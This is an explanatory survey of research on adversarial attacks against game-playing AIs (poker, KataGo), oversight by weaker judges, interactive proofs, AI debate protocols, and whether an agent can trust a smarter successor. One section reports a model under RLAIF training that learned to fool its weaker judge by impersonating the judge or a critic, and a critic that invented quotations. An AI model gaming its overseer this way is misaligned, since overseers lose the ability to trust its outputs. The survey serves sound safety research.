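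No-limit hold'em lets players bet any number of their chips, and the competition version has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so the leading programs in 2016 solved a much smaller game instead. They treated similar hands as identical, considered only a few bet sizes, and translated each real situation into the closest one in the smaller game. Researchers could not compute the best response to any of these programs, so they compared the programs in tournaments.

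Lisý and Bowling developed a simple method for finding out how much an opponent could win at the very least. Their method, called local best response, uses the program's own probabilities to play against it:

1. Start with equal probabilities for all the hands the program could hold.
2. After each of the program's actions, update these probabilities according to how often it would take that action with each hand.
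3. Choose the action with the highest expected payoff, assuming that neither player bets again unless the program folds immediately.

This is a legal way to play, so a perfect opponent would win at least as much.

A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets at the start of a hand. A player who always folds loses 0.75 big blinds per hand on average, because the player's forced bet alternates between 1 and 0.5 big blinds. Local best response won more than 3 big blinds per hand from each of the four competition programs tested, including those that finished second and third in 2016. Against a strong opponent who knew their strategies, these programs would therefore have lost less than a quarter as much by always folding.

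The tournament results did not reveal this weakness. Less than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated the top three programs in their matches with each other. The least exploitable program in the study had also lost to one of the more exploitable ones. *DeepStack* (2017) reports no discernible relationship between exploitability and results against other programs in limit hold'em, where researchers can measure both.

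A program that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to others. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but considered only a few bet sizes. Local best response lost about 0.54 big blinds per hand when it used only these sizes, although a perfect opponent with the same restriction could have won 0.09. With many more sizes to choose from, local best response won 2.4 big blinds per hand.

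Local best response beats programs because it knows how they would play every hand. Its success doesn't come from having more computation, since it looks only one action ahead. *OpenHoldem* (2020) describes a later method that trains a new opponent against a fixed program by reinforcement learning (trial and error) and uses the opponent's winnings to estimate how exploitable the program is.

### What does extra computation buy?

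A game program uses computation to train before the game and to search for moves during it. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained programs to play Hex, a board game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of the board. A program with less training than its opponent could play equally well if it searched more during the game. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes similar trade-offs for language models, though the best balance depends on the model's size and the difficulty of the task.

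The computation needed for perfect play grows quickly with the size of the game. According to *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), Jones found that it grew about sevenfold with each one-step increase in board size. At that rate, five increases would multiply it by nearly 17,000. The computation needed to beat a player who moves at random grew about fourfold with each increase.

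The survey also reports a 2023 study of Connect Four and Pentago by Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros, in which playing strength grew roughly as computation to the power 0.55. If the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of winning, as in common rating systems, a player with ten times as much computation wins about 78% of decisive games. The programs were all trained by the same method, so these results do not show how a program would do against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

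### Superhuman Go programs and weaker opponents

Go has no hidden information, so some deterministic strategy guarantees the best achievable result against any opponent, and a player who knew it would not need private randomness. But finding it would take far too much computation, so Go programs rely on learned judgments and limited search.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading Go program, at settings where KataGo was superhuman. But *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateur players could easily defeat the adversary.

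The adversary usually won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group. KataGo did not detect the danger to the ring until it was too late to save it. The same attack worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

This weakness differs from predictability in matching pennies, because choosing randomly between good moves would not help KataGo if it misjudged the position. The adversary used its computation to practice against a fixed copy of KataGo and find mistakes that KataGo did not make when playing against itself. It did not win by computing more than KataGo in general.

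### Can Go programs learn to defend themselves?

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developer had already tried one of them, starting some of KataGo's training games from positions like those in the attack. KataGo then stopped losing to the original adversary. But when the researchers trained the adversary further, with only 8% as much computation as the defense had used, its win rate rose from 0% to 92%.

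They also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and the rules then prevented it from making an important capture. An adversary using this "gift attack" won 91% of games against a version that searched eight times as much as it needed for superhuman play. Training the adversary took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

Another defense alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo nearly always beat the earlier adversaries when it searched enough. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation as that version, won 81% of their games.

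The third defense was to replace KataGo's neural network with a transformer, the design behind most language models. The new program won two of three games against professionals, but lost 78% of its games against an adversary using another version of the ring attack. This suggests that KataGo's original network design did not cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training process, because a program that trains only against itself may never explore the positions that expose its mistakes.

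More search during the game helped, but not always enough to prevent frequent losses. The adversary that beat the nine-round version 81% of the time won 4% of games when that version searched eight times as much. *Beyond the Board* reports that a 16-fold increase in search reduced another adversary's win rate against KataGo from 65% to 27%. But a newer adversary still won 56% of games against a later version of KataGo at this higher level of search.

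The Go programs used over ten times as much computation as some of the adversaries that beat them, so a defense that relies on learning can fail even when it uses far more computation than the attacker. The defender has to train against many attacks, while the attacker needs to find only one that works. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack took little computation. When they alternated between training attackers and defenders, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

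Tseng and colleagues suggest developing ways to find attacks with less computation, so that programs can train against more of them. They also suggest letting the defender keep learning while an opponent looks for its weaknesses, which would prevent the opponent from practicing against a fixed copy. In the final version of their study, published in April 2025, they still reported that none of their defenses withstood attackers who adapted to them.

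*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MADRID, a method that looks for a fixed program's weaknesses using less computation than training an adversary would. It searches directly for situations in which the program plays badly. This could help developers find more mistakes before release, but an attacker with access to a copy of the program could use it too.

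## How should a judge with more or less computation assess an agent?

To assess an agent, a judge needs something to compare it with. A judge who can compute more than the agent could use their own answers, but that comparison can be unfair. A judge who can compute less may not know the right answers.

### Two reasons for falling short

Suppose an agent scores 60 on a set of problems. The best program that could run on the agent's budget would score 70, and a judge with far more computation scores 95. The agent is 35 points behind the judge, but only 10 of those points are its own failing. It would need more time or memory to gain the other 25. A judge who blames the agent for all 35 makes the same mistake as someone who looks up a remote digit of π and then criticizes another person for not betting on it.

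Even a powerful judge usually doesn't know that the bounded-optimal program scores 70. Comparing every program that fits the budget is much harder than solving the problems. A proof that no program on the budget could score above 70 would make that comparison unnecessary, but such proofs are very hard to find. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) puts the best known lower bound for any explicit problem with checkable solutions at about 5n logic gates for an input of n bits. For inputs of 1,000 bits, that rules out only circuits with fewer than about 5,000 gates.

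The judge can still get a lower bound on the best score possible within the agent's budget by running rival programs on the same budget. If one of them scores 68, the agent's score of 60 is at least 8 points below what its budget allows, and the budget limit accounts for at most 27 points of the shortfall. If every rival scores below 60, the agent might be the best possible, or the judge might have tried the wrong rivals. A judge who tries a thousand rivals should also retest the winner on new problems, since its high score may be partly luck.

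### What does a stronger overseer reward?

An overseer can train an agent without knowing what the best program within the agent's budget would score, because that program earns the highest average reward if the overseer rewards results. Problems arise when the overseer instead rewards agreement with its own answers.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a training method, called amplification, in which the overseer always has more computation than the agent. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* describes the method as starting with weak, safe agents, combining them into a more capable system that is still safe, and repeating the process. A person working with many copies of an agent can compute more than a single copy, so the team can train the next agent.

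One way to train the next agent is to have it imitate the team. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from Christiano's blog, explains how this can go wrong. A person stacks some blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does. If the robot's score depends on how often it does the same thing as the person, its best strategy is to knock the blocks over every time. That matches the person 5% of the time, whereas stacking the blocks slowly, as the trainer wanted, never matches because the person never does it.

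The bet on π has the same problem. Suppose an overseer knows the digits, so it bets whenever the digit is 1 and otherwise takes the certain 0.6. An agent that cannot predict the digits agrees with the overseer half the time whether it always bets or always takes the 0.6. Rewarding agreement therefore gives the agent no reason to take the 0.6, even though doing so pays more on average than betting.

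Christiano usually proposes rewarding an agent for its results or for the overseer's rating of each action, but an agent that maximizes a rating may learn to exploit the rater's mistakes. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes an alternative in which the overseer also changes its behavior. The agent and the overseer each try to imitate the other while an evaluator tries to tell them apart, and the overseer must always complete the task. In the example, the person would learn to stack the blocks slowly, and the robot could then copy a successful attempt.

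This works only if the overseer and the agent can do the task in the same way. If the overseer can only walk and the agent can only crawl, the agent learns nothing about how to move. In the invented example, the overseer would have to demonstrate how to score 70 instead of 95, which requires finding a good method for the agent's budget.

### Interactive proofs

A judge with less computation than the agent can sometimes check an answer that it could not have found, such as the factors of a large number. Other answers have no obvious quick check. For example, an agent might report how many of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings of 100 true-or-false variables satisfy a logical formula.

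In an interactive proof, the judge, called the verifier, asks a powerful prover random questions that a liar is unlikely to answer consistently. To check a count, the verifier first turns the formula into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The formula "x or y" becomes

g(x, y) = x + y − xy,

which adds up to 3 over the four possible settings, because three of them satisfy the formula. The prover has to send a formula for s(x) = g(x, 0) + g(x, 1), and the verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) equals the reported count. The correct formula is s(x) = x + 1, which gives 1 + 2 = 3.

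A prover who claims that the count is 4 has to send a false formula, such as 2x + 1, to pass this check. The verifier then picks a random whole number from 0 to 999 and tests the formula there. If the number is 7, the false formula gives 15, but g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) is 7 + 1 = 8. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula passes this test with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. With 100 variables, the verifier replaces one variable with a random number in each round. After 100 rounds, it calculates g only once, instead of 2¹⁰⁰ times.

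PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though it may need exponential time. Adi Shamir published a proof in 1992 that efficient verifiers can check the answer to any of these problems. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the theorem fails if the computation relies on a black box, such as a person's judgment. The example suggests why, since the verifier caught the lie by setting x to 7, which is neither true nor false. A person who can judge whether a contract clause is fair can't say what their judgment would be if a fact had the value 7.

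### Paying for the truth

Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, let the verifier pay the prover instead of checking the answer. Suppose the prover reports that a fraction q of all settings satisfy a formula. The verifier tests one setting at random and pays

- 2q − q² − (1 − q)² + 1 if it satisfies the formula, and
- 2(1 − q) − q² − (1 − q)² + 1 if it does not.

If the true fraction is p, reporting q instead lowers the average payment by 2(p − q)², so the prover earns the most by telling the truth. For example, if p is 0.25, a truthful report earns 1.625 on average and a report of 0.5 earns 1.5. The prover needs to send only one message and does no work beyond the counting.

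However, the verifier never finds out whether the report is correct. It has to assume that the prover wants the money and can count at no cost. If there are 100 variables, a report that is off by one setting reduces the prover's average payment by only about 10⁻⁶⁰. A prover that pays for its own computation would not count. It could instead test 10,000 random settings and report the fraction that satisfied the formula, which would reduce its average payment by at most 0.00005.

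Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018) study how large the penalty for a wrong answer can be. In *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, a protocol has utility gap u if any wrong answer reduces the prover's payment by at least 1/u, where the total payment is at most 1. A small u therefore gives the prover a reason to do demanding computations.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

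Suppose Alice says there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. The judge asks her to split her count between the lower and upper halves of the range. If she correctly says 97 for the lower half, she has to say 76 for the upper half, which is one too many. Bob points to the upper half, Alice splits it again, and after ten splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to test whether that number is prime, and doubling the range adds one split.

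Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, an efficient judge can get the right answer from a perfectly played debate of polynomial length. Unlike Shamir's verifier, the judge needs no algebra. In a small experiment, an image classifier had to identify handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debating programs chose the pixels.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation. Bob can point to the correct half only if he knows how many primes it contains. For n-bit numbers, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting them takes about 2^(n/2) steps. If Bob cannot run that many steps, Alice can win with a false count that took her no effort. The computation an honest debater needs therefore matters as much as the computation the judge needs.

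### Making honesty affordable

Doubly-efficient debate keeps the work manageable for both the judge and the honest debater. One debater, Alice, carries out a procedure and writes down every step, including her predictions of what a person would say wherever the procedure calls for human judgment. The other debater, Bob, names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that if the procedure takes T steps and each question to a person is at most l bits long, then

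- an honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps,
- the judge needs on the order of l log T steps, and
- the number of human judgments is constant, however large T is.

The honest debater wins even if the other debater has unlimited computation. *Debate is efficient with your time* shows that if a circuit of s gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read only log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

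People do not always agree, so another theorem treats each human judgment as random. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and leaves out a study because she predicts that three-quarters of readers would find it flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of readers, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to her prediction. The theorem requires that shifting the probabilities of all the judgments by at most δ changes the probability of the final conclusion by at most Kδ. The number of human judgments the judge needs then grows with K² but not with T.

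However, the constant is so large that even with K = 1, the published protocol uses about 20 million judgments to check Alice's prediction to within 1/600. A more careful analysis might reduce this number, but the theorem as it stands does not describe a practical debate.

Alice also has to write out an argument that people could, in principle, check from beginning to end. A powerful system might reach correct conclusions for which no argument of reasonable length exists.

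### When nobody can find the mistake

Debaters can avoid writing everything out by splitting a claim into parts and arguing about one part at a time, as in the example with primes. But this allows what researchers call obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime, although it is the product of two secret primes. She divides the smaller numbers into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. Bob can quickly establish that the number is not prime, so he knows that one of her claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to say which one.

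*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) no longer requires Bob to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into q subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she says is too high or too low, and they repeat the process with that subclaim. A person judges the last subclaim. Alice gains only if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's errors, and the gain depends on their size.

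If one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.1. If she hides the mistake again in the next round, his error there is about 0.01. More generally, Bob looks for probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth, the standard that Dwork and colleagues applied to medical predictions.

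To win, an honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim, and her argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has ρ = 4. A chain of q steps that fails if any step fails has ρ = q, because the errors can occur in different cases.

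Suppose the debate has d levels and each condition holds for a random question with probability at least 1 − γ. The main theorem has two parts:

- With probability at least 1 − 2γ over the questions, an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob.
- For any strategy Alice uses, some Bob holds her average payoff to at most Pr[Alice's answer is correct]/ρ^(d+1) + η.

The second part does not require a stable argument, so when Alice's only arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects them even if they are correct. Another theorem covers the case where Alice commits to a strategy before Bob chooses his. If both conditions hold for all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, she answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in every approximate equilibrium. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. A July 2026 version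 corrects this.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but the bound on it is proportional to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question. Bob may also consult Alice's strategy at every step. With five subclaims, five levels, ρ = 2 and a target accuracy of 95%, the bound exceeds 10¹⁴ × n, before any constant factor. The theorem shows that honest debaters don't face an exponential disadvantage as questions get longer, but it gives little assurance about a debate between two systems of equal size.

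### How large a gap can debate bridge?

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured how well language models judge debates between other models. It used Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points higher normally wins 91% of the time. From curves fitted to the results, the paper estimates that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7% of the time when the debaters are 400 points above the judge in general ability, compared with 50% for a judge who guesses. The trend was more encouraging, since better models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge.

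Debate can help a judge assess a much more capable agent. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In one pair, the stronger model could solve 62.5% of the problems alone and the judge only 12.5%, yet adding a critic raised the judge's score by 14 points on a scale of 100. In two pairs much closer in ability, adding a critic made no significant difference.

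The critic helped in the three pairs where it was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions and the judge checked its critiques. In the other two, the judge tended to treat the critic's objection as evidence in itself and checked less than it had without a critic. These judges therefore did not meet the theorems' assumption that the judge checks the disputed step correctly. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Rounds of critique after the first added no measurable benefit.

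People may gain more from debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar technologies before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half of them began with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which might be defending either answer, did not help. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

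The adversarial format of debate may be hard for weak judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers settle their differences step by step instead of debating. This worked 6.3% better than debate for the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse for two stronger ones.

### Training with a weaker judge

The debaters in these experiments did not learn from the judge's decisions, but training gives debaters many chances to discover what persuades a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using only a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Before training was a third complete, about 90% of its answers included comments in which it impersonated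 the judge or a critic.

Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to also act as a critic, rewarding it for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, and stayed near its peak as training continued. When the researchers weakened the judge, letting the first player reply to the critic made up for much of the loss.

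But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 150 words, but that limit can leave too little room to explain a subtle error. With the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations.

They also trained critics on a fixed set of solutions, using the correct answers. A critic that only had to say whether each solution was right learned to do so accurately. One that had to convince the judge of the correct verdict improved very slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent.

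## When is it rational to trust a successor that can think for longer?

An agent that hands its decisions to a successor has to commit before it sees what the successor will do, whereas a judge can usually examine an agent's answer before accepting it. The successor might be the same agent after another year of thought, a modified version of its program, or a new program it has written.

### Approving decisions without predicting them

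*New report* (2015), from the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents a paper in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argue that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as that successor. They call this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vingean reflection is reasoning about a smarter successor in general terms, without predicting its actions in detail.

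Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they had good reason to believe it would play to win and play well.

### The classical case for deferring

In 1984, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle, which requires that

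P_now(A | P_later(A) = x) = x.

Someone who learns that they will be 90% sure of A tomorrow should be 90% sure of it today. Today's probability should therefore be the average of the probabilities they might have tomorrow. If a detective expects a fingerprint test to leave her either 70% or 10% sure that a suspect is guilty, with equal probability, she should be 40% sure now.

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of a perfectly rational agent. If r is the information, then

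E[ maxₐ EU(a | r) ] ≥ maxₐ EU(a),

because the agent can always ignore r and take the action that looked best before. A successor with the same goals and more evidence is in the position of this better-informed agent, so the original agent should let it decide.

Neither argument covers a successor that has the same evidence and only thinks for longer. A classical agent already knows every consequence of its evidence, so further thinking cannot change its beliefs and has no value. If an agent is not logically omniscient, its present beliefs may differ from the average of the beliefs it expects to have later, in which case both arguments fail.

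Suppose an agent gives a mathematical claim a probability of 0.4, but expects a long calculation to raise this to 0.9 whether or not the claim is true. The agent can take either 5 for certain or a bet that pays 10 if the claim is true. It now values the bet at 4 and prefers the 5, but after the calculation it would take the bet. By its present beliefs, the calculation would lower its expected payoff from 5 to 4, so it should refuse to calculate even though calculating is free. Refusing may be wrong, since the calculation might be sound and the 0.4 mistaken, but the classical theory does not explain how to tell whether this is so.

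### The Löbian obstacle

Fallenstein and Soares reviewed research on agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. They doubted that real agents would rely entirely on proofs, but considered formal proof the best available model of abstract reasoning. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that a theorem the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 creates an obstacle for such agents.

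Suppose an agent acts only after it has proved, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms but can find longer proofs. It cannot list the successor's actions, so it needs a general argument:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
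3. Therefore every action the successor takes will be safe.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code, but step 2 is harder to justify. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves p, then p is true" only if T also proves p. If T could prove step 2 for every action, it would therefore prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence S equivalent to "if T proves S, then p is true". Suppose T proves "if T proves p, then p is true".

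- If T proved S, it could also prove that it had done so, and combining these would give a proof of p. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves p".
- Together with the supposition, this gives "if T proves S, then p is true". But that is equivalent to S, so T has now proved S.
- T can verify that it has proved S, and p follows.

The agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms, because a strong theory can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor could approve only a still weaker one, so each generation could prove less than the last. Trusting the successor without proof can also go wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the procrastination paradox, in which agents that trust their future selves without reason put off tasks forever. For example, an agent that must press a button once, on any day it likes, may wait every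 day because it trusts itself to press it later.

### Proofs of limited length

Real successors can search only for proofs up to some length, but this doesn't necessarily remove the obstacle. For any particular limit, T can prove "if p has a proof this short, then p is true", for example by checking every possible proof up to that length, but then the agent does all its successor's work.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed that a general argument still fails. Let p(k) be a claim about the number k, such as "action number k is safe", and let f(k) be a limit on the length of proofs, in characters. If T proves that

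for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true,

then T also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. In a well-designed proof system, this holds for any computable limit that grows faster than the number of digits in k. An agent that trusted its successor's proofs in this way would therefore have to conclude that all actions above the threshold are safe.

The same theorem can help agents cooperate. Critch considers a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot looks for a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two copies of FairBot can cooperate, although it seems that each would wait for the other and both would defect. Critch put this case to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none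 of them at first gave the right answer with a valid argument.

Let p(k) be the claim that FairBot cooperates with its copy. FairBot's code ensures that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. The bounded theorem then implies that T proves p(k) whenever k is large enough, so both copies cooperate. Earlier programs cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so adding a comment to one copy's code made them defect. Critch's result also covers programs with different code, as long as each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will.

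FairBot is hard to exploit because, if T is reliable, no proof exists that a defector will cooperate. But the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with k, so searching them all is rarely practical. FairBot needs to prove only one fact about its opponent, whereas an agent that builds a successor has to trust it with decisions that neither of them has thought about yet.

### What a logical inductor expects of its later self

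*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that needs only high probabilities may therefore be able to trust a successor that uses the same methods.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved several results of this kind for logical inductors, whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. Let Xₙ be a quantity between 0 and 1 that an efficient program can write down, and let f(n) be a day later than n. If Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, then

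Eₙ(Xₙ) − Eₙ( E_f(n)(Xₙ) ) → 0 as n grows.

The inductor's current estimate approaches what it expects to estimate later. If it kept pricing claims at 40 cents while expecting to price them at 90 cents later, a trader could profit by buying at the lower price and selling at the higher one. So in the long run, an inductor avoids the conflict between present and expected beliefs that made the earlier agent refuse to think.

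The self-trust theorem is closer to van Fraassen's principle. Roughly, it states that

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p,

with an error that shrinks to zero. Suppose an inductor currently gives a claim a 20% chance. If it learned that after more thought it would give the claim more than 95%, it would raise its probability to at least about 95% at once.

Taken literally, this formula would be wrong for some sentences about the later self. Let φ be the sentence "on day f(n), the price of this sentence will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, φ is false. Today's inductor is therefore right to assign φ a probability near zero given that condition, even though its later self will assign at least 50%. The exact theorem allows for this with a condition that takes effect gradually as the later price rises above p. If the inductor learns only that the later price will be extremely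 close to 50 cents, it gives φ a probability of about 50%.

Logical inductors can also learn to trust axioms stronger than their own. Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, cannot prove its own consistency, but ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Suppose an inductor learns only from the theorems of Peano arithmetic, and ZFC is consistent. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's confidence on day n that ZFC yields no contradiction within f(n) symbols approaches certainty as n grows. But it never becomes certain that either theory is free of contradictions in proofs of every length. If an efficient program can list a series of inconsistent theories, the inductor also learns to distrust them, often long before anyone could find the contradictions.

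A logical inductor could therefore have grounds to trust a successor that reasons from stronger axioms, while a proof-based agent has trouble approving even one that uses the same axioms. However, a consistent theory can prove false statements. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it remains consistent after adding the false axiom that it is inconsistent. But a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove a false claim that a finite computation could check, such as a claim about what a program outputs after a million steps.

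### A later self or a different agent?

These theorems are about one reasoner at different times. Its later prices come from the same algorithm and the same theorem prover, so the results do not cover a program written by someone else, even a much better one. They also hold only in the limit, so they guarantee nothing about the particular day when the agent must decide whether to hand over control.

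The theorems also cover only beliefs, not goals. *Embedded Agency* points out that building a new agent raises the problem of value loading, which is giving the agent the right goals. A program could evaluate every chess position perfectly and still be a bad choice of player if its goal were to lose. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it themselves.

### An informant who chooses which proofs to show

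A successor can mislead the agent even if it shows its proofs instead of asking for trust, because it can choose which proofs to show, and thinking for longer gives it more to choose from. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes how an informant who announces only provable statements can push a computable Bayesian reasoner's beliefs up and down as far and as often as they like.

Suppose the reasoner gives a probability of 50% to each of two unrelated claims, A and B, and the informant has disproved B. The informant announces "if B, then A", which is true because B is false. The reasoner rules out the case in which B is true and A is false, which had a probability of 25%, so the probability of A rises to 0.5/0.75, or 67%. A second announcement of this kind raises it to 80%, and ten raise it to 99.9%. The informant can then lower it again by announcing "if C, then not A" for other false claims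 C.

A logically omniscient reasoner would know that B was false and would not change its mind about A. A computable reasoner always still has claims like B that it has not ruled out, because no program can identify every disprovable statement. In this example, reading the informant's proof would help, since the proof works by refuting B. But *All mathematicians are trollable* shows that updating on the fact that a statement is provable, instead of on the statement itself, is not enough.

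In 2018, Sam Eisenstat found a prior that limits this kind of steering. The reasoner treats the announcements as random draws from a fixed distribution μ, excluding any statement that contradicts earlier ones. It updates on which statement was announced as well as on that statement's truth. A itself could always be the next draw, so its probability never falls below μ(A) unless the earlier statements rule it out. The same is true of "not A". If both have a weight of 1% in μ, the informant can move the probability of A only between 1% and 99%. The reasoner's beliefs also converge to a coherent probability distribution, so the informant cannot make them oscillate forever.

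A reader's comment on *An untrollable mathematician illustrated* notes that logical inductors also resist such steering, although their prices are not exactly a Bayesian probability distribution. Their prices always converge, but an informant who wants to influence a single decision only has to push the agent's beliefs the wrong way once, which long-run convergence does not prevent. The agent could also consider why the informant chose those proofs, but this would require predicting someone who has thought for longer.

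### Trust between successive agents

Demski and colleagues define trust this way: one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given a certain set of possible modifications. The definition applies to an agent and its future self, to a person and an AI system, and to an AI system that could manipulate a person.

By this definition, an agent may distrust a successor that has the same goals and more information. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. A policy of paying gains $45 on average. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so a successor that considers only the consequences from that point on will refuse. Before the toss, the agent would therefore want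 to modify its successor. Good's theorem does not apply, because the predictor's payment depends on how the agent would use the information.

Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, an agent handles this case by choosing the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses its whole policy this way never strictly prefers to modify itself, if payoffs depend only on its outward behavior. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent chooses all its successor's actions in advance, which a realistic agent could not do.

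Another of their theorems covers an agent that chooses one action at a time and knows only that its later choices will follow the same rule. This fits the Vingean principle better, but it requires strong assumptions. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one situation, and the agent must coordinate with itself. An agent could fail to do so if, for example, it has to choose twice between a red and a green button and forgets its first choice. Suppose it gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the probability that its other choice is red is above 2/3, it will choose red, so it could gain from a modification that forced it to choose green.

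The agent must also estimate the value of its best later action as accurately as if it knew which action that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

They suggest logical induction as a starting point for agents that cannot meet this requirement. But an updateless agent keeps the commitments its earliest self would have made, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, so a successor that has thought for longer has good reason to distrust its predecessor. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to act on what it has since worked out unless it has a good reason not to. They conjecture that additional rationality conditions would make a theorem possible, but have not proved one.

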